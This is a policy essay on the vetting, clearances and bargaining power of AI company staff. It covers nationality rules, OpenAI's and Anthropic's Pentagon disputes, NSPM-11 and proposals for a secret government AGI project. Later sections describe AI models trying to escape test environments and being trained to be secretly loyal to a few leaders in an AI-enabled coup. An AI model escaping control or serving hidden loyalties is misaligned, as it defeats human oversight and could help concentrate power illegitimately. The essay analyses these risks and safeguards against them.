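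The government has not ruled out using such letters. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that they do not need approval from other departments. He added that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026).

The administration later drew up a framework for handling new models but had not published it by mid-October, so foreign engineers had no public rule to consult. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it let companies share them with foreign governments.

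### How many people a citizens-only rule would remove

No AI company publishes the nationalities of its staff. The best available figure is from CSET, a Georgetown research center, which found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Khawam and Schnabel cite this figure and a finding from MacroPolo's talent tracker that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The MacroPolo figure is based on where people studied, so it includes some who have since become American citizens.

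Neither figure counts non-citizens, which makes a large difference to the number of people removed. The table shows how many people each rule would remove from a team of 100, under three invented assumptions about the 70 who are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The other 30 are all citizens.

| Status of the 70 | Removed by a citizens-only rule | Removed by a rule against foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
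| All on temporary visas | 70 | 70 |
| 20 citizens, 20 permanent residents, 30 on temporary visas | 50 | 30 |
| 40 citizens, 20 permanent residents, 10 on temporary visas | 30 | 10 |

Even the middle case would disrupt most working groups. If managers had picked five people from this team at random to maintain one component, there is about a 3 percent chance that all five could stay under a citizens-only rule, and about a 16 percent chance under a rule against foreign persons.

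A real company's share could be higher or lower than 70 percent. The Georgetown figure is more than three years old and describes leading researchers, while companies also employ ordinary software engineers, lawyers and sales staff. A company with defense contracts may already prefer citizens, and one that recruits mainly from American doctoral programs may employ many people on student or work visas.

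### The case for exclusion

Some politicians want to keep Chinese nationals out of sensitive research. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Department to curb their access to the national laboratories, which received more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. The senators have also introduced a bill to limit access by people from adversarial countries, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026).

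Supporters of blanket nationality rules cite China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services. An engineer who is loyal to an American employer may still have parents in China whom officials can threaten. A blanket rule also spares investigators from predicting what each person will do, which they do badly.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of stealing the company's AI secrets while he was building a business in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

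A citizens-only rule would not have stopped Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes or the other Americans in PERSEREC's database of spies. Many of those spies had foreign attachments, which is a reason to ask people of any nationality about their foreign ties.

### Wen Ho Lee and the China Initiative

Asking about foreign ties can also go badly wrong. Wen Ho Lee was a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos and a US citizen with a clearance. In the late 1990s investigators suspected him of giving China the design of the W88, an American nuclear warhead, although hundreds of offices and contractors outside the laboratory had received information about it. He lost his job in March 1999. Prosecutors never charged him with passing the design to China, but that December they charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

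Lee had copied a large amount of weapons data onto unsecured computers and portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58. The judge apologized to him and said that officials had misled the court. Lee's conduct justified taking away his clearance, but not treating him as a proven spy.

In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases by December 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the main law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links to Chinese institutions.

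Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The campaign also had successes, including the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine designs. The department ended the campaign in February 2022. Officials said they had found no bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the campaign had created a harmful impression of bias.

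### Vetting by access and contacts

Khawam and Schnabel propose a middle course that matches vetting to the harm a person's access could do. Most employees would face only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries and business interests or continuing contacts there. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

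Opponents of a harsher policy warn that it would send researchers abroad, above all to China, which actively recruits them. Qian Xuesen is the standard example. People who make this argument about AI often have an interest in it because they work for companies that want to hire worldwide. The argument is still plausible, because a researcher barred from working on the best models in one country has an obvious reason to look elsewhere.

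Graded vetting is fairer than exclusion, but it could leave employees with little protection against mistakes. California, where most of the leading labs are headquartered, gives employees the right to request a copy of a background report an outside firm prepares on them. Tom Lyons, of an organization that combats economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies cannot run proper counterintelligence checks if candidates may read the results. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that, under a presidential memorandum offering federal help with vetting, the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer who lost access this way might never learn whether the reason was a relative in China or a complaint about a military contract.

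### Hard to replace, easy to remove

Foreign engineers as a group are too important to exclude without serious loss. This probably helps explain why the industry's objections succeeded before the executive order, and why Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees several days before he lifted the controls on Fable 5. But the companies did the bargaining, and they wanted to keep their staff at work, not to protect anyone's freedom to refuse it.

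A foreign engineer acting alone is in a much weaker position. They may depend on a visa, an export license and the employer's vetting, and losing any one of these can end the job. People on H-1B visas, the usual kind for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, while an American who quits in protest can look for work for as long as their savings last.

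Engineers who know this may decide not to sign a letter or organize a walkout. If half of a team has reason to stay quiet, a protest can lose many supporters before anyone is punished. Nobody has reported how many of the anonymous signers of Google's April 2026 letter were foreign nationals.

There is no public evidence that the government or an AI company has used a nationality rule to remove an employee for protesting. The rules would make this easy, however. A manager who wanted to break up a protest would need to exclude only three or four organizers, not half the staff, and losing them would do the project little harm.

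## Cleared staff and closed-off teams at AI companies

Most engineers at American AI companies hold no clearance, so apart from the nationality rules, their employers decide how to vet them and what to let them see. By 2026 the leading companies had borrowed several methods from government, including closed project areas, background checks and staff who look for insider threats. OpenAI had also promised that employees with clearances would help oversee the military's use of its models. These employees could see things the rest of the company could not, so they might serve as a check on the Pentagon. But OpenAI has published little about what they are allowed to do if they object.

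### Tents and locked buildings

At OpenAI, a "tent" is the group of people allowed to know about a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that colleagues were in the same tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. According to Constantin's summary of a later investigation by the newspaper, by November 2026 the company also had physical "tented spaces", turnstiles, and meeting rooms with different access rules. OpenAI's head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

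Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Some of its recruits from US intelligence agencies have "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a securities filing before it listed its shares in November 2026. It wrote that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Anthropic described the false applications as something that had already happened, whereas many of the risks companies list in such filings are hypothetical.

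In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to secretly record conversations in an executive conference room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television, apparently installed two days earlier. Cameras allegedly showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, and security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November, and the allegations remain unproven.

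If the allegations are true, OpenAI's access rules did not keep him out of the room. The case gives the company a reason to close off more of its offices, whatever a court decides.

Tents and locked buildings make it harder for staff to learn about a contested project before it is finished, but they have not stopped staff from acting together on matters that are already public. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google jointly filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. None of these companies has published how many people its vetting rejects or whether its internal-risk staff read employees' messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have used these tools against dissent.

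### Researchers "in the loop"

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, sets three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI said its cleared engineers would help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company would run its own "safety stack", the software that screens users' requests and the models' answers. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI said its classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests, would let it verify that the military respected the red lines. The company also said it could terminate the contract if the government violated it.

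OpenAI obtained more than Google did in April, when Google agreed to help adjust its AI's safety settings at the government's request. But OpenAI published only a few passages of the contract, and none mentions cleared staff or the safety stack. Those promises appear in the company's own description, so outsiders cannot check how firmly the Pentagon accepted them.

The phrase "in the loop" could also mean very little. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human in the loop is usually someone who must approve a strike before it happens. OpenAI did not say that any use of its models requires a researcher's approval. Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a launch officer can refuse to turn a key, but a researcher who only watches has no similar way to withhold consent.

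OpenAI's text does not give cleared researchers a right to halt a use, tell uncleared colleagues about it or report it outside the company. A researcher could ask managers to block a use through the safety stack or to terminate the contract. But if the managers lacked the right clearance, the researcher could not lawfully explain why. The managers might then have to decide whether to terminate the contract on the word of a few employees whose evidence they could not examine.

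Those employees might also miss a violation. The Defense Department announced that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of AI prompts in five months, according to a July letter to the department from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). If users of classified systems wrote 30 million prompts in 150 days, or 200,000 a day, twenty researchers who each read 500 a day would see 5 percent of them. The researchers would have to rely on classifiers to choose which prompts to read, and a request to analyze location data may look the same whether it concerns foreigners or Americans.

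### What later documents revealed

The best later evidence comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. Under an amendment dated February 27, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations around the world. The promise of embedded engineers therefore has a basis in the contract, but their job is to help the military use the system, which is an awkward fit with overseeing it.

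The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. The section may give the cleared safety researchers real powers, or it may only require reports. The Intercept found no such section in its documents on Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the outlet was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements.

Another document asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom refuses military requests. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this document was the signed contract, then retracted the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when the company objected. If so, the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, and OpenAI still had enough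 leverage in February to get the wording removed.

There is no public record of a cleared OpenAI employee stopping or reporting a military use, though secrecy would probably hide such an event. OpenAI's February terms may also have changed. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI. Warren asked whether the February terms still applied, and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond a general permission for lawful use.

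Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, did resign over the February agreement. She left in March because the company had not sufficiently defined the deal's limits before announcing it, NPR (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". Kalinowski could explain her decision because she objected to how the company had reached a publicly announced deal. A cleared researcher who resigned over a particular military operation could not describe it, and colleagues might learn as little about the reason as Joseph Rotblat's did when he left Los Alamos.

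### Whom a cleared engineer may tell

A cleared engineer who sees something illegal has lawful ways to report it. Several laws protect engineers who report, but each has gaps.

| Law | Staff covered | Where they may report | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractor law (section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code) | Employees of Defense Department contractors and subcontractors | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company managers who handle misconduct | Creates no new right to disclose classified information |
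| Intelligence whistleblower laws | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees | The procedure for urgent complaints to Congress excludes differences of opinion about policy |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | AI company employees whose work includes managing the gravest safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities and company managers | Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government |

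The defense contractor law matters most for OpenAI's staff, because the company announced on March 2 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models. The law protects reports of legal violations related to a contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An engineer with classified evidence must still send it through a secure channel to someone authorized to receive it, such as the Defense Department's inspector general. Giving it to a journalist could be a crime, even if the evidence showed that the government had broken the law.

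The law may not cover everyone at an AI company. The Pentagon signed OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an "other transaction", an agreement that falls outside most procurement law. An employer could argue that staff working under such an agreement are not protected. Congress could remove the doubt by naming these agreements in the statute.

Whether a complaint is protected also depends on its content. If the military used a model to monitor Americans illegally, an engineer could clearly report it. If officers lawfully used the model to choose targets and the engineer thought it too unreliable for that, the complaint would be much harder to fit into any protected category. A use that was legal but broke OpenAI's contract would fall somewhere in between. OpenAI tied most of its published limits to existing law, which makes them weaker as promises but means an engineer could more often report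 a breach.

Reporting can also put the engineer's clearance at risk. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance, including a contractor employee's, in retaliation for a lawful report. But the engineer has to appeal within the executive branch, because courts can rarely review the decision under *Egan*. An OpenAI researcher who lost a clearance this way might keep their job but would no longer see how the military uses the models.

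### NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would limit what an AI company could do even if its cleared staff persuaded it to act.

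The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to cancel contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year but must notify two of the president's assistants of each one.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack. If cleared researchers discovered that a military unit was monitoring Americans, and OpenAI added a classifier to block the unit's requests, officials could call this an unapproved change to a system the military needs. OpenAI could reply that the same memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance. A single block would probably not amount to the repeated conduct that leads to cancellation, but a cautious company would ask the government first, and its power to stop a government use would then depend on the government's permission.

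The rule has a sound security purpose, because a supplier's off switch is dangerous if a hacker, a foreign agent or one angry engineer can reach it during a battle. Requiring government approval for changes prevents one side from acting alone, a little like the two-person rule. It also gives the government a veto over changes that the company's own staff consider necessary for safety.

Other parts of the memorandum would make any one company's staff easier to replace. Agencies must bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.

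The memorandum also offers "willing" companies help with vetting their personnel, as part of wider partnerships to protect AI technology from theft. This could help them find impostors whom a private background check would miss. But it could also lead government officials to judge the reliability of thousands of engineers who never applied for a clearance, and the memorandum has no rules about what officials may consider or how an employee could challenge their advice.

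### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute over Anthropic's terms for military use of its model, Claude. The company allowed many national security uses, but its contract barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. He then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

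Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, and the results conflict. On August 27, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

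On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, a request that was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

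The appeals court's reasoning could affect any company that wants to keep some control over how the military uses its AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized, and the court treated that fear as sufficient. OpenAI's control over its safety stack could raise the same fear, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. The difference may be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract, while Anthropic insisted on limits that did not depend on the government's reading of the law.

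### Who decides what is lawful?

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. The White House's fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes soldiers as answering to the president, who answers to the voters. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not a software company's executives or safety researchers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that supplies an essential system and then keeps control over lawful uses of it.

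This argument is strongest against a company that could switch off a model during an operation, when the military has no time to find another. It is much weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did. Anthropic did state its limits in its contract, though the Pentagon feared the company would enforce them by changing the model.

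The appeal to lawful use also depends on the law being clear. Warren points out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. On such questions, an "all lawful uses" clause lets the executive branch decide what it may do until Congress or a court intervenes.

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist who lost his clearance in 2025, thinks Congress should settle these limits. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Michael Horowitz, he argues that NSPM-11 establishes who controls a deployed system but not who has the authority to decide what it may lawfully do. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply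 it.

Leaving the decision to Congress would answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. But Congress would need to know how the military uses the models, and even the suppliers may not know. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Cleared staff working with the military might be able to answer such a question. The defense contractor law lets them take evidence of a violation to Congress, but it does not clearly protect them for telling legislators about a lawful use they think Congress should forbid.

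## Proposals for a secret, government-run AGI project

Most engineers at American AI companies still work without a clearance. Since 2024, several writers have proposed or predicted a government project that would vet the most important engineers and move their work to guarded sites. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, and later superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Most of the personnel rules in these plans would make it harder for staff to refuse, though one plan would let a junior engineer briefly halt the work.

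### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some kind of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", a chapter of his online book *Situational Awareness*, he compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He expects the leading labs to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a national effort.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The recommendation included no rules about staff. Hastings-Woodhouse describes safeguards for such a project without taking a side on whether it should exist.

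*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the consulting firm Gladstone AI, contains the most detailed personnel plan. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They redacted parts of the text and left most of their sources anonymous, so readers cannot check some of the strongest claims.

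| Proposal | Who would face vetting | How the project would divide the work | Who would command | What staff could refuse or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A core team of a few hundred researchers | The core team would move to a secure location | The government, perhaps with Senate-confirmed officials | No mechanism given |
| Harris and Harris | Everyone on the project | Remote sites, with major decisions known to few people | Government supervisors, with companies closely involved | A duty to report problems, with whistleblower protection |
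| Hastings-Woodhouse | Core staff, with lighter rules for a team working on treaty verification | Separate teams for safety research, audits and risk estimates | A board created by Congress on safety, policymakers on strategy | Technical staff could halt a training run or file a formal dissent |

### Who would get in

Harris and Harris recommend vetting that goes well beyond an ordinary clearance. Investigators would ask where a candidate's relatives live and check the candidate's travel history. Once someone joined, the project would monitor their communications and could inspect their personal phone and laptop. It would also track "employee atmospherics and trends", roughly the mood of the workforce. A security team that tracks mood would probably detect employees organizing a protest, in addition to detecting spies.

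Proponents consider the government's Top Secret process too slow and would rely on private background checks instead. An executive order, meant to prevent wrongful termination lawsuits, would let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on these checks. Engineers at private companies would then be in a similar position to Thomas Egan, the Navy laborer who lost his job over a clearance decision that the appeals board had no power to review on the merits.

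Citizenship rules would exclude much of the current workforce. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading labs were foreign-born, so they propose expanding an existing exception for foreign specialists. They also warn that China pressures researchers abroad through their families, starting with small penalties such as limiting a relative's healthcare.

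RAND researchers have proposed milder forms of vetting for private AI companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe three:

- The government could give full clearances to citizens in sensitive jobs, even if they do no government work.
- It could run part of a clearance investigation and share its findings with the employer. This might cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
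- A company could submit names and receive only a pass or a fail for each person, based on records of terrorism, serious crime and ties to foreign intelligence.

The third option has a precedent in the chemical industry, where a similar program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. This option would probably do the least harm to a collective veto, because officials would not examine anyone's opinions or messages. But Mitch and colleagues warn that old or incomplete records could produce false matches, and an engineer who received only a "fail" would struggle to contest it.

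Companies may soon adopt strict rules without a national project. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, describes security that could plausibly defeat the most capable state attackers, known as Security Level 5. It groups staff into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at higher levels. It leaves open whether companies can vet people well enough without government help. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

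The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how such vetting could go. A Pentagon contract gives an invented company two months to get clearances for everyone working on its models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people worried about AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work. One spy remains despite the vetting. The scenario illustrates how a deadline set for security reasons could also lead to the removal of likely objectors, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

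### Weights, ideas and remote sites

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its workers. An AGI project could hardly do the same, because its engineers would know what kind of system they were building. It would instead need to protect the model's weights and the ideas used to train it.

Protecting model weights need not isolate many people. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that introduced Security Level 5, said in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the strictest rules would cover only small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most other staff do not need to read the weights and could work more or less normally.

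Ideas are harder to contain. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. To keep such insights secret, a project would have to restrict who talks to whom. These restrictions would cover far more people than Nevo's small groups and make it harder for colleagues to share doubts with each other.

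Harris and Harris would also build new sites far from cities, where foreign agents would find it harder to eavesdrop. They expect many of the best researchers to come anyway, because these researchers see the work as a calling. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, disagreed. He told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

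If Ball is right, researchers could bargain over the terms before joining, as the physicists recruited for Los Alamos did when they refused to work in uniform. But that leverage depends on being able to work elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take control of the computing power needed for advanced AI. This could amount to a ban on similar work outside the project, though whether the law would permit it is disputed. Researchers who still joined might also be the most committed to the project and the least likely to refuse.

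### The case for government command

An American engineer who refuses to build a model may prevent very little if a rival state can steal it. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead over China until the labs are secure, because China can copy whatever the labs develop. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them.

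Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They rely heavily on unnamed officials, though the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows that theft from AI companies happens. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign unless US intelligence agencies helped it and the government protected its data centers.

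Supporters also argue that the public should control such a powerful technology. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon of its time, at least at first, and thinks no chief executive should command it. Democracies already put their armies under elected governments. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained those governments, while the special boards that AI companies created have a much shorter track record.

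This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to a company, but a weaker one for secrecy, because voters and legislators cannot check a project they know nothing about. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem and wants Congress involved, whereas almost no members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris borrow rules from the command of nuclear weapons. They think the Energy Department would probably have to own the project, but most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it well from day to day. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. The two-person rule would also apply to any AI that became very good at persuasion, so no one on the team could use it alone.

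### An emergency brake for junior staff

Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff far more power than the other plans do. An engineer who suspects that a model in training has become dangerous, for example because it is trying to escape its test environment, would tell a designated colleague, who must stop the training run. The engineer would then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's safety monitors. If they find the threat credible, it goes within a few more hours to a senior official and the board, which decides whether to resume training.

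The model for this is the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. But that right only lets a worker decline dangerous work, not stop the whole project.

An objector could also file a formal dissent. Three experts, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would review it, and a representative could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. The law protecting contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" may not help much, because the risks of a new AI model are often hard to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore favors a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

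A spy or saboteur could abuse the power to halt work, so the project might let staff request a halt but not order one. The board would rule only on technical safety and leave questions of use to policymakers. It could stop engineers from training a model that might escape their control, but it could not stop a president from using a well-controlled model in a war. Szilard's petition against using the atomic bomb without warning would have fallen outside its authority.

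Harris and Harris focus on how the project's overseers get information. Dozens of people told them that AI companies filter what the government learns by sending policy staff in place of researchers, and they want the overseers to talk to researchers constantly. This would help only if researchers felt free to speak candidly. A researcher whose phone and messages the project monitors may be reluctant to criticize it, even to an overseer.

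### How the circle could shrink

The three proposals in the table assume that the project would need a sizable human staff, at least at first. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens when the project no longer needs one. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country.

They argue that an AI that can design weapons or break into military networks would be too dangerous to release, so the project would restrict access to employees, and later to a few of them. Its leaders could demand full access for themselves on grounds of national security or productivity. Once AI can do AI research, they could also replace the researchers. The few people left could then order the AI to make later systems, including those the military uses, secretly loyal to them, and no independent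 expert would be able to notice.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, like Gene Sharp, starts from the premise that rulers depend on other people. A leader who wants to seize power today needs many helpers and must give them reasons they can accept, but AI workers could follow orders with far fewer qualms. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of the human check that could be lost. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented a worse outcome.

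Aschenbrenner similarly writes in a footnote that a private company's chief executive attempting a coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work. The same reasoning applies to an official in charge of a government project.

An abuse is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent with 300 people (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and just under 10 percent with ten. The real chances are unknown, and people chosen by the leader would probably be less likely to speak out.

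Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse orders that would help a coup. Such refusals could replace some of the protection that human staff provide, but it is hard to specify what an AI should do when officials disagree about what is legal. The leaders of a secret project might also decide how to train its AI.

### Sharing access and information

Forethought advises governments not to centralize AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. It accepts that a single project could ease the race between companies, spend more on safety and better protect its models from theft. But the government would then depend on one supplier, and outside auditors might be too far behind to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models.

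If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought recommends a partnership with companies rather than outright nationalization, with oversight by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries. It also recommends telling employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors what the AI can do and how people use it. Employees and auditors should also have access to its most advanced research abilities, because the leaders could otherwise use those abilities to hide something that nobody else could detect.

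Forethought would also divide the development process among several human teams, even after AI could do all of the work, so that no leader could control the whole project alone. Groves compartmentalized work too, but he did it so that few people would know enough to betray the whole project.

Sharing information more widely also creates more opportunities for spies. In the earlier example, adding 20 outside overseers to a circle of ten would raise the chance of exposing an abuse from just under 10 percent to 26 percent, but each new person could also leak to China. This conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a legislator can learn who has been using the model and for what without knowing how to train it. A record of the model's use would also be less useful to a rival than its weights.

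A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as contract terms between a company and the government, cannot change without the other side's consent. Others would be harder to abolish if officials had adopted them early and shown that they did not slow the work much.

### Staff leverage in late 2026

AI company employees can still organize in public. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had unusually broad support, with signers from competing companies. They asked for government action and did not threaten to stop work. Members of a secret project could find it much harder to organize such a letter, and could not lawfully support it with classified evidence.

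Forethought cites researchers' high salaries as a sign of their bargaining power. It proposes that researchers organize around individual pledges not to support certain uses of AI, backed by boycotts. High pay suggests that a company would struggle to replace its researchers, but it also gives them more to lose by quitting.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that staff are still necessary. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In early 2025, researchers had told Harris and Harris that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away.

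The 88 percent figure does not measure how many people the lab needs. If 900 of a lab's 1,000 engineers walked out, AI would still complete 12 percent of the usual changes alone, and the remaining 100 engineers could handle about another 9 percent, so work would fall to about a fifth of its normal level. But if better AI let each remaining engineer steer ten times as many changes, those 100 could replace everyone who had left. The walkout would then barely slow the lab's work, even though a person would still be involved in 88 percent of the changes.

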